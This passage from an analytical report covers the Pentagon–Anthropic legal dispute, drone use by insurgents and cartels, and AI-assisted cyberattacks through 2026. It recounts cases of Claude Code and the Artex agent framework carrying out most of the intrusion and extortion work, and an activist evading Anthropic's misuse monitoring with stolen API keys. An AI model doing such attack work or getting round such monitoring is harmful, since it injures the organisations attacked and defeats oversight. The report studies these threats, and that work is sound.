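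Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that companies doing business with the military could have no commercial dealings with Anthropic, and on 3 March he formally designated it a supply chain risk. The next day a senior Pentagon official was still sending Amodei draft contract language and wrote, "we are very close here".

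Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California temporarily blocked the measures in the spring and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it, and that Hegseth had no authority to order contractors to boycott Anthropic. But she wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another AI supplier.

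On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result, voting two to one to uphold the Pentagon's label under a 2018 law on supply chain security (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority found that the dispute was about a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not about Anthropic's support for AI regulation. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao had called the technology "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

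The judges also disagreed about how much control Anthropic has over a model once the military is using it. Lin relied on evidence that the company cannot change the model, switch it off or see what users ask it, and so has no technical means of enforcing its two restrictions. The appeals court pointed out that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and that Claude had refused requests from government users more than once. Lin attributed one such refusal, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, to the agency's use of the ordinary commercial model, and noted that Anthropic helped to fix the problem. Both courts are partly right, because Anthropic cannot switch a model off remotely, as a satellite operator can with its service, but it can shape the model's behaviour before delivery. The Pentagon can reduce this influence, though not remove it, by testing each model before use.

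On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The company argues that the decision leaves American businesses open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision on the request by 20 November.

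So far the Pentagon has the stronger position on its own purchases, but it did not get what it first asked for, Claude without the two restrictions. Anthropic kept them at the risk of a heavy loss, and it told Judge Lin that the full set of measures would cost it billions of dollars of revenue in 2026. The Pentagon could break with Anthropic partly because it had other suppliers, and OpenAI announced its own deal within hours. Anthropic's new model, Mythos, was harder to replace. In April, while the government was defending its ban in court, White House officials and Amodei discussed collaborating on the model, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun using it.

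### Who prevailed, and why

| Conflict | What the government did | What the company did | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China and its technology companies, 2020–21 | Stopped a share sale, imposed fines, removed an app | Complied | The government won |
| United States and NSO Group, from 2021 | Restricted sales of American technology to it | Found American buyers | NSO was weaker, but the spyware trade continued |
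| United States and Nvidia, from 2022 | Required export licences | Lobbied for exceptions | The government kept control but granted some exceptions |
| Pentagon and Anthropic, 2026 | Excluded it from military work | Refused the terms and sued | The Pentagon won on appeal but did not get the contract it wanted |
| Ukraine and SpaceX, 2022–26 | Appealed to Musk and to Washington | Limited or refused service, though the White House may have ordered the 2026 limits | Ukraine could not secure reliable access |

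Governments did best against companies subject to their laws. Ukraine did worst because it had no authority over SpaceX and no substitute for its service. This pattern fits Farrell and Newman better than Bremmer's original thesis. It gives some support to his later one, because the dispute over Starshield shows how hard it can be to tell a company's decision from a government's. But a handful of conflicts can't settle the question, especially since governments may avoid fights they expect to lose, leaving no record of them.

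Strange would also have objected that open conflicts are the wrong place to look. A company with structural power rarely has to defy governments, because it sets the options they choose from. Anthropic, for example, decided to withhold Mythos from the general public without any government ordering it to, and few governments could have done anything about it if the company had decided to sell the model to everyone in April.

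Governments come to depend on today's technology companies, as they did on the East India Company, for work they cannot quickly do themselves. This gives the companies an advantage, even though they have none of the East India Company's taxpayers, territory or soldiers.

A company is therefore in a much stronger position if it would take a long time to replace. In March 2026 the Pentagon gave its staff 180 days to remove Claude from its systems. Replacing SpaceX's Starlink would require thousands of satellites and the rockets to launch them, and SpaceX is also one of the Pentagon's most important launch providers. Mollman notes that Congress would therefore find it hard to cut SpaceX's funding without disrupting the armed forces. Competitors can weaken such a position, but SpaceX's satellite competitors are still years behind.

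## Armed drones in the hands of insurgents and criminals, 2014–2026

Since 2014, insurgents and criminals have turned consumer drones into weapons, which has given many of them air power for the first time. Anyone can buy a small drone, and most need only a radio link to fly, although Ukraine relies on SpaceX's satellites for some of its drones. Drones have nearly all the features that Cronin lists as attracting small groups to a technology, and they are probably the strongest current evidence that destructive capability is spreading.

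### From hobby shops to battlefields

The Islamic State, the jihadist group that seized large parts of Iraq and Syria in 2014, first used drones to scout and to film propaganda. In October 2016 one of its drones exploded in northern Iraq and killed two Kurdish fighters who had picked it up. By early 2017 the group was bombing Iraqi troops in Mosul from quadcopters, small drones with four rotors. The head of US special operations forces later described a day when some 70 drones in the air nearly halted the Iraqi advance. Iraqi forces still recaptured the city in July 2017. *African Non-State Actors Put Drones on the Attack* (Dass, 2025) points out that the group could experiment so often because it held a large territory.

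The war in Ukraine then spread knowledge of drone warfare beyond the armies fighting it. After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, both armies adapted hobby drones such as the Chinese-made Mavic, which sells for under $4,910 according to allAfrica's *Is Africa Becoming a New Arena for Adaptive Drone Warfare?* (2026). In 2023 they began to use large numbers of first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers into the target while watching through the drone's camera. The Africa Center for Strategic Studies' *Military Drone Proliferation Marks Destabilizing Shift in Africa's Armed Conflicts* estimates that drones caused 70% of battlefield deaths and injuries in Ukraine in 2024. Soldiers posted videos of their strikes, so people elsewhere could see which methods worked. The UN Mine Action Service's *Uncrewed aircraft systems with explosive payloads* (2026) cites reports that members of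 Mexican and Colombian criminal groups joined Ukraine's foreign legion to get drone training.

Resistance groups that took up arms after Myanmar's military coup of February 2021 used both commercial drones and home-built fixed-wing aircraft. *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups* (Estrada Bata and Morais Figueiredo, 2026) attributes the rapid spread there to commercial parts, public instructions and networks in which groups shared what they had learned. In *How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones* (Horsey, Ellis and colleagues, 2025), Richard Horsey of the International Crisis Group considers drones a key element in the resistance's unprecedented victories over fortified army bases. The junta then adopted drones and countermeasures with Chinese and Russian support, which Horsey thinks has blunted the rebels' advantage but not erased it.

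The first drone attack in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, came in September 2023, when JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in the region, dropped two bombs on a rival militia in central Mali. Neither exploded. By April 2026 JNIM and a separatist group, the Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), were using drones alongside ground troops in a joint offensive across Mali, in which the FLA captured the northern city of Kidal. *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones* (Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) calls drones a major factor in the rebels' resurgence and says they have ended the air superiority that jets and helicopters once gave governments.

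Latin American gangs first used drones for smuggling. Drones were carrying contraband into prisons by 2014, mainly in Brazil, according to Amaya's *Drones are becoming organized crime's weapon of choice in Latin America*, and Mexican cartels have used drones in attacks for at least five or six years. Colombian groups began using armed drones a little later, but many had recruited explosives experts from the guerrilla army that made peace in 2016. Colombia now has more drone attacks by armed groups than any other country in the Americas, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Deadly Drone War Terrorizing Colombia* (2026).

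### Help from governments

Some groups get drones from a state sponsor instead of buying them, much as the Afghan guerrillas got the Stinger missile, so their attacks partly reflect the sponsor's strength. The Houthis, who have controlled Yemen's capital since 2014, have long-range drones based on Iranian designs. Sudan's Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group fighting the army, has no air force, but it has large Chinese combat drones and other drones that the Africa Center says the United Arab Emirates supplied. Neither group could have developed such aircraft from hobby parts.

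In Mali, the FLA's drones appear to be commercial models that smugglers bring into the desert, but a spokesman for the group told Reuters that Ukrainians trained its fighters in 2023, on a 30-day course outside the country. Reuters could not establish who gave the training. The FLA first used one-way attack drones about ten months after the course, against Malian and Russian forces. In September 2026 CNN reported that around fifteen Ukrainian specialists were working with the group, and one Ukrainian operator said he coordinated its operations remotely, according to allAfrica's *Who Wins From Ukraine's Drones in Mali?* (2026). The FLA denies that Ukrainians took part directly in its operations, and Ukraine's foreign ministry denies supporting illegal armed groups.

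Skill also passes between groups. Dass reports that an FLA officer linked to its drone operations joined JNIM in mid-2024, after which JNIM's drone activity increased. UN experts found that 13 Islamic State trainers travelled from the Middle East to the Lake Chad region late that year. Groups still look for teachers even though there are plenty of instructions online, which fits the history of tacit knowledge. But drone skills can be taught in 30 days, which is far too little time to learn to build a centrifuge.

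### What the counts measure

ACLED, a non-profit that monitors conflict, produces most of the statistics on armed groups' drones. Its researchers collect reports from news media, aid organisations and local observers, and record what the same opponents did in one place on one day as a single event. ACLED's *What's driving conflict today?* (2025) counted 469 non-state groups that had used drones in an attack at least once in the previous five years, 58 of them for the first time in 2025.

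Based on ACLED's figures, growth in the number of groups using drones appears to have slowed, although ACLED describes the growth since 2020 as exponential. If 411 groups had used drones by the end of 2024, an average of about 100 a year started doing so from 2021 to 2024, compared with 58 in 2025. Some of the 411 may have started before 2021, which would make the slowdown look bigger than it was. Still, most of the groups best placed to use drones may already have them.

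The ICRC's survey found that 12% of about 380 armed groups, or only about 45, use aerial weapons. The two organisations define armed groups differently, and ACLED includes gangs, small militias and groups that attacked with a drone only once. A group that dropped one dud bomb counts as much in ACLED's total of 469 as JNIM, to which ACLED attributes 187 drone attacks between 2023 and mid-November 2026. The number of users therefore shows how far drones have spread but is a poor measure of their military effect.

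The number of drone attacks reported in Colombia depends heavily on who is counting, based on figures in The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026).

| Year | Attacks counted by ACLED | Attacks counted by Colombia's defence ministry |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 | 0 |
| 2024 | 38 | 61 |
| 2025 | 149 | 333 |

The ministry counts "effective attacks" on the security forces, which it can take from its own units' reports, whereas ACLED depends mostly on what becomes public and may combine several strikes into one event. UNMAS counts 119 officially reported incidents for 2024, which presumably include attacks that failed or had other targets. Reporters have probably paid more attention to drones each year, but the ministry's and ACLED's counts, though made differently, both rose about four- or fivefold between 2024 and 2025, so most of the increase is probably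 real.

ACLED recorded about 670 armed-drone events across Latin America between 2018 and 21 August 2026, over 72% of them since January 2025. Some may be government strikes. Totals for Africa vary even more between sources. ADF, a magazine on African security, cites nearly 60 insurgent drone attacks across the continent in 2025, almost three times as many as the year before. ACLED recorded 235 by JNIM, the FLA and its predecessors alone since 2023. Either there were far more attacks in 2026 than in 2025, or the sources are counting different things.

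Colombia's military says that armed groups launched roughly 400 drone attacks from April 2024 to January 2026, killing nearly 60 soldiers and police officers and injuring close to 300, according to Newser's *Drug Gangs Here Turn Cheap Drones Into Killing Machines* (2026). That is about one death for every seven attacks, not counting civilians and rival fighters. The UN Mine Action Service (UNMAS) thinks the groups are trying to control routes for drug trafficking and illegal mining rather than defeat the army. They can do this without killing many people if police stop patrolling and villagers obey them. ACLED recorded drone attacks in 12 Colombian municipalities in 2024 and 41 in 2025.

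### The Houthi campaign in the Red Sea

No other non-state group has used drones with as much economic effect as the Houthis. They began attacking merchant ships in November 2023, saying they were supporting the Palestinians in the war between Israel and Hamas. They used missiles and explosive boats as well as drones. They sank four ships and captured another, the *Galaxy Leader*, by landing gunmen from a helicopter. Lloyd's List, a shipping publication, counted 99 attacks and hijackings, according to Maritime Professional's *Suez Canal Rebound Muted Despite Houthi Attack Stoppage* (2026). Noon Post reports more than 190 incidents by mid-2025, apparently using a broader definition.

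Most shipping lines sent their vessels around southern Africa instead. Before the attacks, 495 to 500 ships a week crossed the Suez Canal. In the first nine months of 2025 the average was 229, according to figures from the shipbroker Clarksons in India Seatrade News. The attacks kept away more than half the traffic, although the risk was fairly small. Even at the 2025 rate, more than 20,000 ships would have crossed during the 23 months of attacks, so there was less than one attack for every 200 crossings.

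The United States organised a naval coalition in December 2023, and American and British aircraft began bombing Houthi launch sites the following month. A European Union naval mission began escorting ships in February 2024. The heaviest American bombing began in March 2025 and ended in May with a truce under which the Houthis agreed not to attack American ships. In July they sank two merchant ships from other countries. They last attacked a ship that year on 29 September and announced a halt on 11 November, a month after a ceasefire in Gaza. The timing suggests that the ceasefire did more to stop them than the bombing.

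Ships were slow to return, and traffic through the canal in the first week of 2026 was still 60% below the same week in 2023. On 28 February a war with Iran began, and Iran effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz. Saudi Arabia sent more of its oil through a pipeline to the Red Sea, and by May tanker traffic there had recovered to roughly 30% below its old level, according to S&P Global, but container lines stayed away.

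On 20 July 2026 the Houthis declared a maritime embargo on Saudi Arabia, and they soon attacked its oil installations too. Traffic through Bab el-Mandeb, the strait at the southern end of the Red Sea, fell by 56%, according to *Bab Al Mandeb ship traffic slumps 56% since Houthis' Saudi embargo* (Rahman, 2026). Only 15 commodity vessels passed through on 26 July by Rahman's count, or 11 according to CNA's *Red Sea shipping slows after Houthi attack on Saudi Arabia, data shows* (2026). On 11 August an attack on a small cargo ship in the strait killed six people, the first known deaths from attacks on shipping there in this round of fighting. Yemen's government blamed three Houthi ballistic missiles, according to the Associated Press' *Iranian-backed Houthis kill 6 in attack on vessel* (2026). A drone then injured three coastguards trying to rescue the crew, according to Yemeni military sources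 cited in MarineLink's *Four Killed in Houthi-Backed Red Sea Attack* (2026). By mid-August, after nearly three years and several bombing campaigns, the Houthis could still disrupt the route.

This is strong evidence that a non-state actor can now contest a sea that navies once controlled. Nye wrote in 2010 that no such actor could control an ocean. The Houthis do not control one either, but they have denied others much of the use of this sea. They are a poor example of a small group, however, because they tax and govern a large part of Yemen. They also have Iranian help, and the ships they attack must pass through a narrow strait beside their coast.

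### The cost of shooting down a drone

Politico reported in December 2023 that the US Navy was firing missiles that cost up to $2.1 million each at Houthi drones that cost an estimated $2,000. The most expensive missile therefore cost as much as 1,050 drones. If each drone cost $20,000, a more realistic price for a long-range model, the ratio would still be 105 to 1. Justyna Gudzowska of The Sentry, an investigative organisation, told Reuters that "the economics favour the attacker" in the Sahel too.

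The ratio leaves out what the interceptor protects. Suppose a drone has a probability p of destroying something worth V, and an interceptor that costs C is certain to stop it. Firing saves money on average if

p × V > C

so the lowest probability at which it makes sense to fire is C/V. The values in the table are round numbers and count only property.

| Target | Value | A $2.1 million missile pays if the chance of destruction exceeds |
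|---|---|---|
| Destroyer | $2 billion | 0.1% |
| Merchant ship with cargo | $100 million | 2.1% |
| Army lorry | $100,000 | Never |

Firing a $2.1 million missile is an easy decision for a captain when it saves a destroyer with 300 people aboard, but an army couldn't afford to do the same for every $100,000 lorry. Ukraine has dealt with this by building interceptor drones for a few thousand dollars each. At $2,500, an interceptor would be worth using whenever the chance of losing the lorry exceeded 2.5%. These interceptors suit slow drones at short range and can't stop a ballistic missile.

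The calculation should also include the value of the trade route. Going around Africa adds about $1 million to the cost of a ship's passage, according to S&P Global. With some 270 fewer crossings a week in 2025, the extra cost could have reached $270 million a week. The US Navy said in January 2025 that it had fired about 120 SM-2 missiles in the Red Sea since late 2023. At $2.1 million each, that would be about $250 million, so the missiles fired over that period may have cost less than one week of detours. But they didn't bring the ships back, because shipping lines were reacting to the attacks that might get through.

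Insurance prices support this. According to gCaptain, insurers charged about 0.5% of a ship's value to cover war risk in the Red Sea before the Gaza ceasefire, and about 0.2% by early December 2025. For a ship worth $100 million, the charge fell from about $500,000 to about $200,000, both well below the cost of the detour. Many companies still preferred the longer route, presumably because they worried about their crews and didn't want to rearrange their schedules again if the attacks resumed.

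Cheap drones also use up a defender's missiles, which money cannot quickly replace. A destroyer carries about 90 missiles and has to return to port to reload, and factories make only a limited number each year. The price ratio matters most in a long campaign, where the attacker can keep launching drones until the defender runs short.

### Governments have more drones

ACLED also found that states took a direct part in 74% of the violent events it recorded in 2025, the largest share in its six years of global data. State forces committed 35% of violence against civilians, up from 20% in 2020. If drones were simply moving force from states to small groups, we would expect both shares to fall. But the 74% is weaker evidence than it looks, because it includes events in which rebels attacked government troops, and because much of the year's violence came from the war in Ukraine, which was at its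 most intense since 2022. Non-state groups and mobs still committed about two-thirds of violence against civilians.

Haiti's security forces have used small armed drones against the gangs that control much of the capital. According to a Human Rights Watch report that Amaya cites, the drone strikes killed at least 1,243 people between March 2025 and January 2026, including 17 children and at least 43 adults who were reportedly not gang members. That is about twenty times the number of soldiers and police officers that Colombia's armed groups killed with drones over a longer period. In Mali, air and drone strikes by the government and its Russian allies more than doubled after the April offensive, and recorded deaths from them rose by nearly 150% (Lewis 2026, *Russia's Africa Corps deploys new drone in Mali as strikes increase*).

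Larger drones favour governments more clearly. The political scientists Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argued in *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016) that advanced drones would spread slowly because they need a sophisticated industry to build them and a large organisation to operate them. The Turkish Bayraktar TB2, the most popular combat drone in Africa, partly supports this. It costs about $5 million, and a typical package has six aircraft with control stations and equipment that take months of training to use. But many fairly poor governments have bought it, so operating an advanced drone is much easier than developing one. The Gillis' argument is also consistent with simple drones spreading quickly, because they need neither a large industry nor a large organisation.

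Drones have rarely won wars for African governments. The Africa Center credits them with decisive roles in the defence of Tripoli in 2020 and in Ethiopia's war against Tigrayan forces, who had advanced to within 200 km of the capital. In both cases, the opposing forces were moving in the open with long supply lines. In Somalia, insurgents responded to strikes by dispersing and hiding. Brendon Cannon of Khalifa University, interviewed in allAfrica's *Africa's Drone Wars Are Growing*, attributes drones' limited success to distance, dust, thin infrastructure and inexperienced crews. The TB2 drone's range of about 300 km is short for the Sahel, and one of Burkina Faso's five TB2s crashed in 2023. That year, a Nigerian strike reportedly meant for terrorists killed about 85 civilians because of a wrong grid reference.

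Cannon thinks drones work better against loose networks of militants than against massed troops, but the Africa Center disagrees. The Tigrayan retreat supports the Center's view, although Ethiopia also had a large army on the ground. Cannon and the Center agree that drones cannot hold territory, which limits insurgents as much as states. JNIM and the FLA, for example, needed fighters on the ground for their April offensive.

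The balance may have shifted since those assessments. In October 2026, another Africa Center publication, *Lessons from Africa's Drone Wars* (Allen, 2026), concluded that easier access to drones had given non-state actors an advantage. This is convincing for the Sahel, where armies had relied on aircraft that rebels could not match. In Myanmar, however, the junta caught up once it had foreign support.

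### What AI adds

Jamming normally defeats a drone by cutting the radio link to its pilot. Once the pilot marks a target on the screen, AI software on the drone can follow it for the rest of the flight without that link. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in 2025 that such guidance raised the success rate of Ukrainian strikes from 10–20% to around 70–80%. Other software detects vehicles and people by itself, or navigates by comparing the camera's view with stored images when satellite navigation fails.

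In *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, Fishman (2026) expects terrorists to use AI-guided drones within the next few years. An army needs software that can reliably tell an enemy vehicle from a friendly one, but a terrorist who is willing to hit the wrong person can use a much cruder model. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, may therefore be good enough, and a drone could run one without any company seeing how it was used. Fishman discloses that he co-founded a firm that sells safety services to AI companies. His argument about precision is sound, but his conclusion is a forecast.

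There is little public evidence so far that non-state groups use AI to guide weapons. UNMAS describes Colombian groups' drones as mainly remote-operated, and Amaya's experts knew of no criminal group in Latin America that had used even a one-way attack drone. The FLA avoids jamming by controlling drones through a long fibre-optic cable, which is simpler than using AI guidance. AI can also teach novices, but the Delhi case that CSIS describes involved explosives rather than drones and rests on investigators' allegations.

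This could change fast, judging by how quickly earlier drones spread. FPV drones became common in Ukraine in 2023, and the FLA was using one-way attack drones by July 2024. If factories start selling cheap guidance modules to hobbyists or to both armies in Ukraine, smugglers could presumably bring them to the Sahel as they have drones. AI would then replace some of the piloting skill that groups have needed teachers to learn.

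### Defending against drones

Jamming drones' radio signals is still the most common defence. Nigeria has bought handheld jammers, and Colombia's army has created a battalion with jamming equipment. But jammers can also disrupt civilian communications, and they don't work on drones controlled through fibre-optic cables. Armies therefore combine them with radar and acoustic sensors, nets, guns and interceptors. US forces have used a laser to shoot down three drones near the Mexican border, and Mexico says its 165 counter-drone systems along that border are producing good results.

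Manufacturers and regulators have limited control over who uses drones and how. Drone makers, unlike makers of dynamite, can build restrictions into their products, but Colombian groups hire technicians to remove them. DJI, the Chinese company that makes the Mavic, suspended sales in Russia and Ukraine in April 2022, but both armies kept getting its drones through other countries. In July 2025, Colombia's government proposed compulsory registration and a ban on drones that carry explosives, and the bill was still before the Senate that October. By then the country had 7,291 registered drones, up from 55 in 2022, and nearly all their owners presumably had lawful uses for them. Dynamite posed a similar problem for regulators because mines and railways needed it.

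The hardest part of defending against drones is covering every possible target. In December 2025 Colombia announced an "Anti-Drone Shield" estimated to cost $1.69 billion, or more than $4 million for each of the roughly 400 attacks its military had counted. That might be worth paying if the system lasts for years and attacks keep increasing, but armed groups are present in 71% of the country's municipalities and can choose where to strike. A government will naturally protect its bases, airports and pipelines first. UNMAS found that in many Colombian villages, people's only defence is to listen for the buzzing and try to get away.

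## AI and cyberattacks by small groups, 2017–2026

Software spreads even more easily than drones because copies are free and don't need to be smuggled across borders. In 2017, secret US government hacking tools leaked online and contributed to two of the most damaging cyberattacks on record. By then, criminal gangs were building a market for renting one another's skills. Since 2025, AI models have done a growing share of the work in cyberattacks by both governments and criminals.

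### Leaked government tools

In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the National Security Agency, the American agency that intercepts communications. Nobody has publicly established who the group was. One tool exploited a flaw in Windows. Microsoft had released a fix the month before, but many organisations had not installed it.

On 12 May, ransomware called WannaCry began using this flaw to spread from computer to computer by itself. Ransomware locks a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them. WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and the health service in England cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. A British researcher, Marcus Hutchins, halted most of the spread within hours when he found what amounted to an off switch. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. The attackers collected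 only about $140,000.

NotPetya, which appeared on 27 June 2017, looked like ransomware but destroyed files permanently. The attackers sent it out in an update to accounting software popular in Ukraine, and it spread to multinational companies with offices there. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to rebuild much of its computer network. The White House estimated the total damage at $10 billion and blamed the Russian military, although Russia's state oil company was among the victims.

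The two worst attacks after the secret weapons leaked were apparently the work of governments that already had capable hackers, so the leak moved power mainly from one state to others rather than to small groups. Criminals used the same Windows flaw for years afterwards but did not cause comparable damage.

### Ransomware and rented skills

Even without AI, ransomware gangs reduced the skill each attacker needed by dividing the work. In "ransomware as a service", developers write the software, run the website for negotiating with victims and take a share of each ransom, while "affiliates" carry out the attacks. Other criminals sell access to networks they have already broken into, so an affiliate may not need to know how to break in.

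In May 2021, affiliates of the group DarkSide attacked Colonial Pipeline, which carries almost half the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut the pipeline for several days and paid about $4.4 million, part of which the FBI later recovered. In February 2024, an attack on Change Healthcare, which processes medical payments, left hospitals and pharmacies across the United States unable to collect money they were owed. Change Healthcare's owner paid a $22 million ransom, and the affiliate who carried out the attack then complained that its ransomware group had kept all of it.

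Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that ransomware victims paid $1.25 billion in 2023 and about $814 million in 2024, after police had disrupted two of the biggest groups and more victims had refused to pay. Many gangs, though non-state actors, also depend on Russia's unwillingness to prosecute them for attacks abroad and would be much weaker without it.

### What Anthropic found among its own users

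Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) gave the first detailed account of AI doing most of a criminal's work. One person had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to steal data from potentially 17 or more organisations in a month, including healthcare providers and emergency services. Claude Code is an AI agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks with many steps and little human direction. The extortionist claimed to be doing authorised security testing. Claude searched for vulnerable systems, helped during the break-ins, sorted the stolen data and studied victims' finances to work out how much to demand.

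The extortionist threatened to publish the data instead of locking files, and usually demanded between $75,000 and $500,000. Anthropic reported the demands but not any payments, so it is unclear how well the scheme worked. Anthropic also found someone selling ransomware written by AI, which brought AI into the existing ransomware rental trade.

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had disrupted a spying campaign by a group it suspected of working for the Chinese government. The group had connected Claude Code to ordinary security-testing software so that the model could carry out steps of an attack as well as suggest them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important decisions. The group attacked about thirty organisations and broke into a few. Claude's output sometimes included made-up results, such as passwords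 that did not work, so people had to check it.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It gave each account a risk score out of 100 by adding points for the kind of attacker, Claude's contribution, and the actual or possible harm. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

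That increase is hard to interpret. Anthropic selected accounts whose activity it could describe in detail, so the sample does not show how common such attackers are among its users or elsewhere. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. The score also adds points instead of multiplying them, so an attacker can score fairly high without having harmed anyone.

The study is more useful on how attackers used Claude. About 69% used it to develop tools such as malicious software, while only 54 of the 832 used it to move through a network they had already entered. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 overall, partly because the scoring treats such activity as riskier. An attacker's technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, accounting for about 8% of its variation. If that is true more generally, people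 with little skill can get nearly as much out of AI as experts. But the most skilled attackers may also be the best at avoiding a ban, and so be missing from the data.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) went further, concluding that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". Its main cases involved very different people.

| Attacker | Targets and results | What the attacker already had |
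|---|---|---|
| Suspected Russian state operator | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and Europe; stole military drone technology | Probable support from an intelligence service |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group | Many companies, including a software firm through which they took data on about 200 of its customers | Ways to sell stolen data and extort victims |
| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 organisations; more than a dozen possible new software flaws in one month | Computing degrees in progress and an internship at a security company |
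| Lone French-speaking activist | European parties, media and think tanks; about 140,000 records, including political opinions | Stolen access to AI models |

Anthropic judged that campaigns like these would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. The cases are good evidence that fewer people can now attack more organisations, but weaker evidence that skill no longer matters, because most of the attackers had some relevant training or the support of an organisation. The lone activist is the best example of a small actor doing something new, but stealing political records is very different from stealing military technology.

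Anthropic says it chose the most notable cases and that they are not typical. It also sees only misuse of its own models. Unlike Nobel, Anthropic can monitor how customers use its product, but the activist evaded this monitoring for a month by using keys stolen from legitimate users. None of the hacking cases involved Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos. One Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, partly in a failed attempt to get access to an unreleased Claude model.

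### Artex, Cairn and the attacks of autumn 2026

By the summer of 2026, attackers no longer had to build their own software for directing AI agents. Artex, which appeared on a code-sharing site that summer, directs AI agents to pursue a goal that the user states in ordinary language. It has no AI model of its own, so the user connects it to another developer's. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) warned that people with minimal technical expertise could use it to attack many organisations at once. Some intruders went from choosing a target to gaining administrator-level access in less than three hours.

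Artex's developer, a Chinese security engineer according to The Wall Street Journal, said he had intended it for authorised testing. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) reports that he denied responsibility for any crimes and removed the code. By then others had copied it, and a commercial version was on sale. In early November researchers found more than 1,600 Artex control panels exposed on the internet, though some may belong to legitimate testers.

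According to the FBI, the copies of Artex that attackers controlled ran mostly on Chinese models, particularly a cheap family from DeepSeek that showed no sign of refusing the work. Anthropic cannot ban these users or count them in its reports.

Cairn is a similar tool. Amazon attributes break-ins at several Asian universities to Chinese hackers using it, and Google reports its use against American aerospace companies (*CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, Greig, 2026).

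On 1 December the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) confirmed that attackers were using such tools against government. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) refers to "numerous incidents" at federal civilian agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. CISA would not tell reporters how many federal agencies the attacks had affected.

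Four days later, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) described campaigns that had targeted government, law enforcement and other sectors since at least October. The FBI uses "super intelligence" to mean AI because an executive order requires the term, according to Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026).

Several attacks still have no publicly identified culprit.

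| Target | Tool | Who did it |
|---|---|---|
| ConnectWise, an IT management company, and its customers | Artex | Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese government, according to Microsoft |
| Universities in Asia | Cairn | Chinese hackers, according to Amazon |
| South Korean financial institutions | Artex | Unidentified attackers who wanted money, according to the FBI |
| The CIA and two other US intelligence bodies | Artex, allegedly | Not established |
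| Organisations covered by the FBI's 5 December warning | Artex and similar tools | The FBI named nobody |

The allegation about the intelligence agencies comes from news reports that Greig summarises in *Microsoft: China's Salt Typhoon hackers are using Artex* (2026). The US departments of Defense, Treasury, Transportation, Justice and Agriculture also disclosed breaches that autumn, but nobody has publicly tied all of these to AI. According to Skinner, officials attributed most of the season's widespread outages to technical faults rather than attacks.

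Anyone can download Artex, so investigators who find it in a network learn little about who is responsible. Investigators used to treat a complex operation as a sign that a government was behind it, but Anthropic no longer thinks this is reliable. Governments can benefit from the confusion, as James I benefited from being able to disown the Virginia Company.

The scale of the attacks is uncertain too. The FBI's original alert says the ConnectWise attack "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customer systems, while the version in the Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026) says only that it led to attempted sign-ins. *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026) reports that Microsoft attributes a wider campaign to the same group, and that most of the campaign's targeting failed. The attackers still gained lasting privileged access at many organisations.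 In the South Korean attacks, they stole personal information about some 67,000 people.

### How many more attacks were there?

Reuters surveyed 16 security, technology and insurance companies about October 2026, which some of them called "Black October". Many reported 30% to 100% more breaches than a year earlier or than in the rest of 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026). Kroll counted 72% more incidents than in October 2025, and Booz Allen Hamilton counted 27% more. Sygnia, an Israeli company, saw attacks triple. On 29 October it turned away as many victims as it had in the first six months of the year. Hackers stole $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance the same day.

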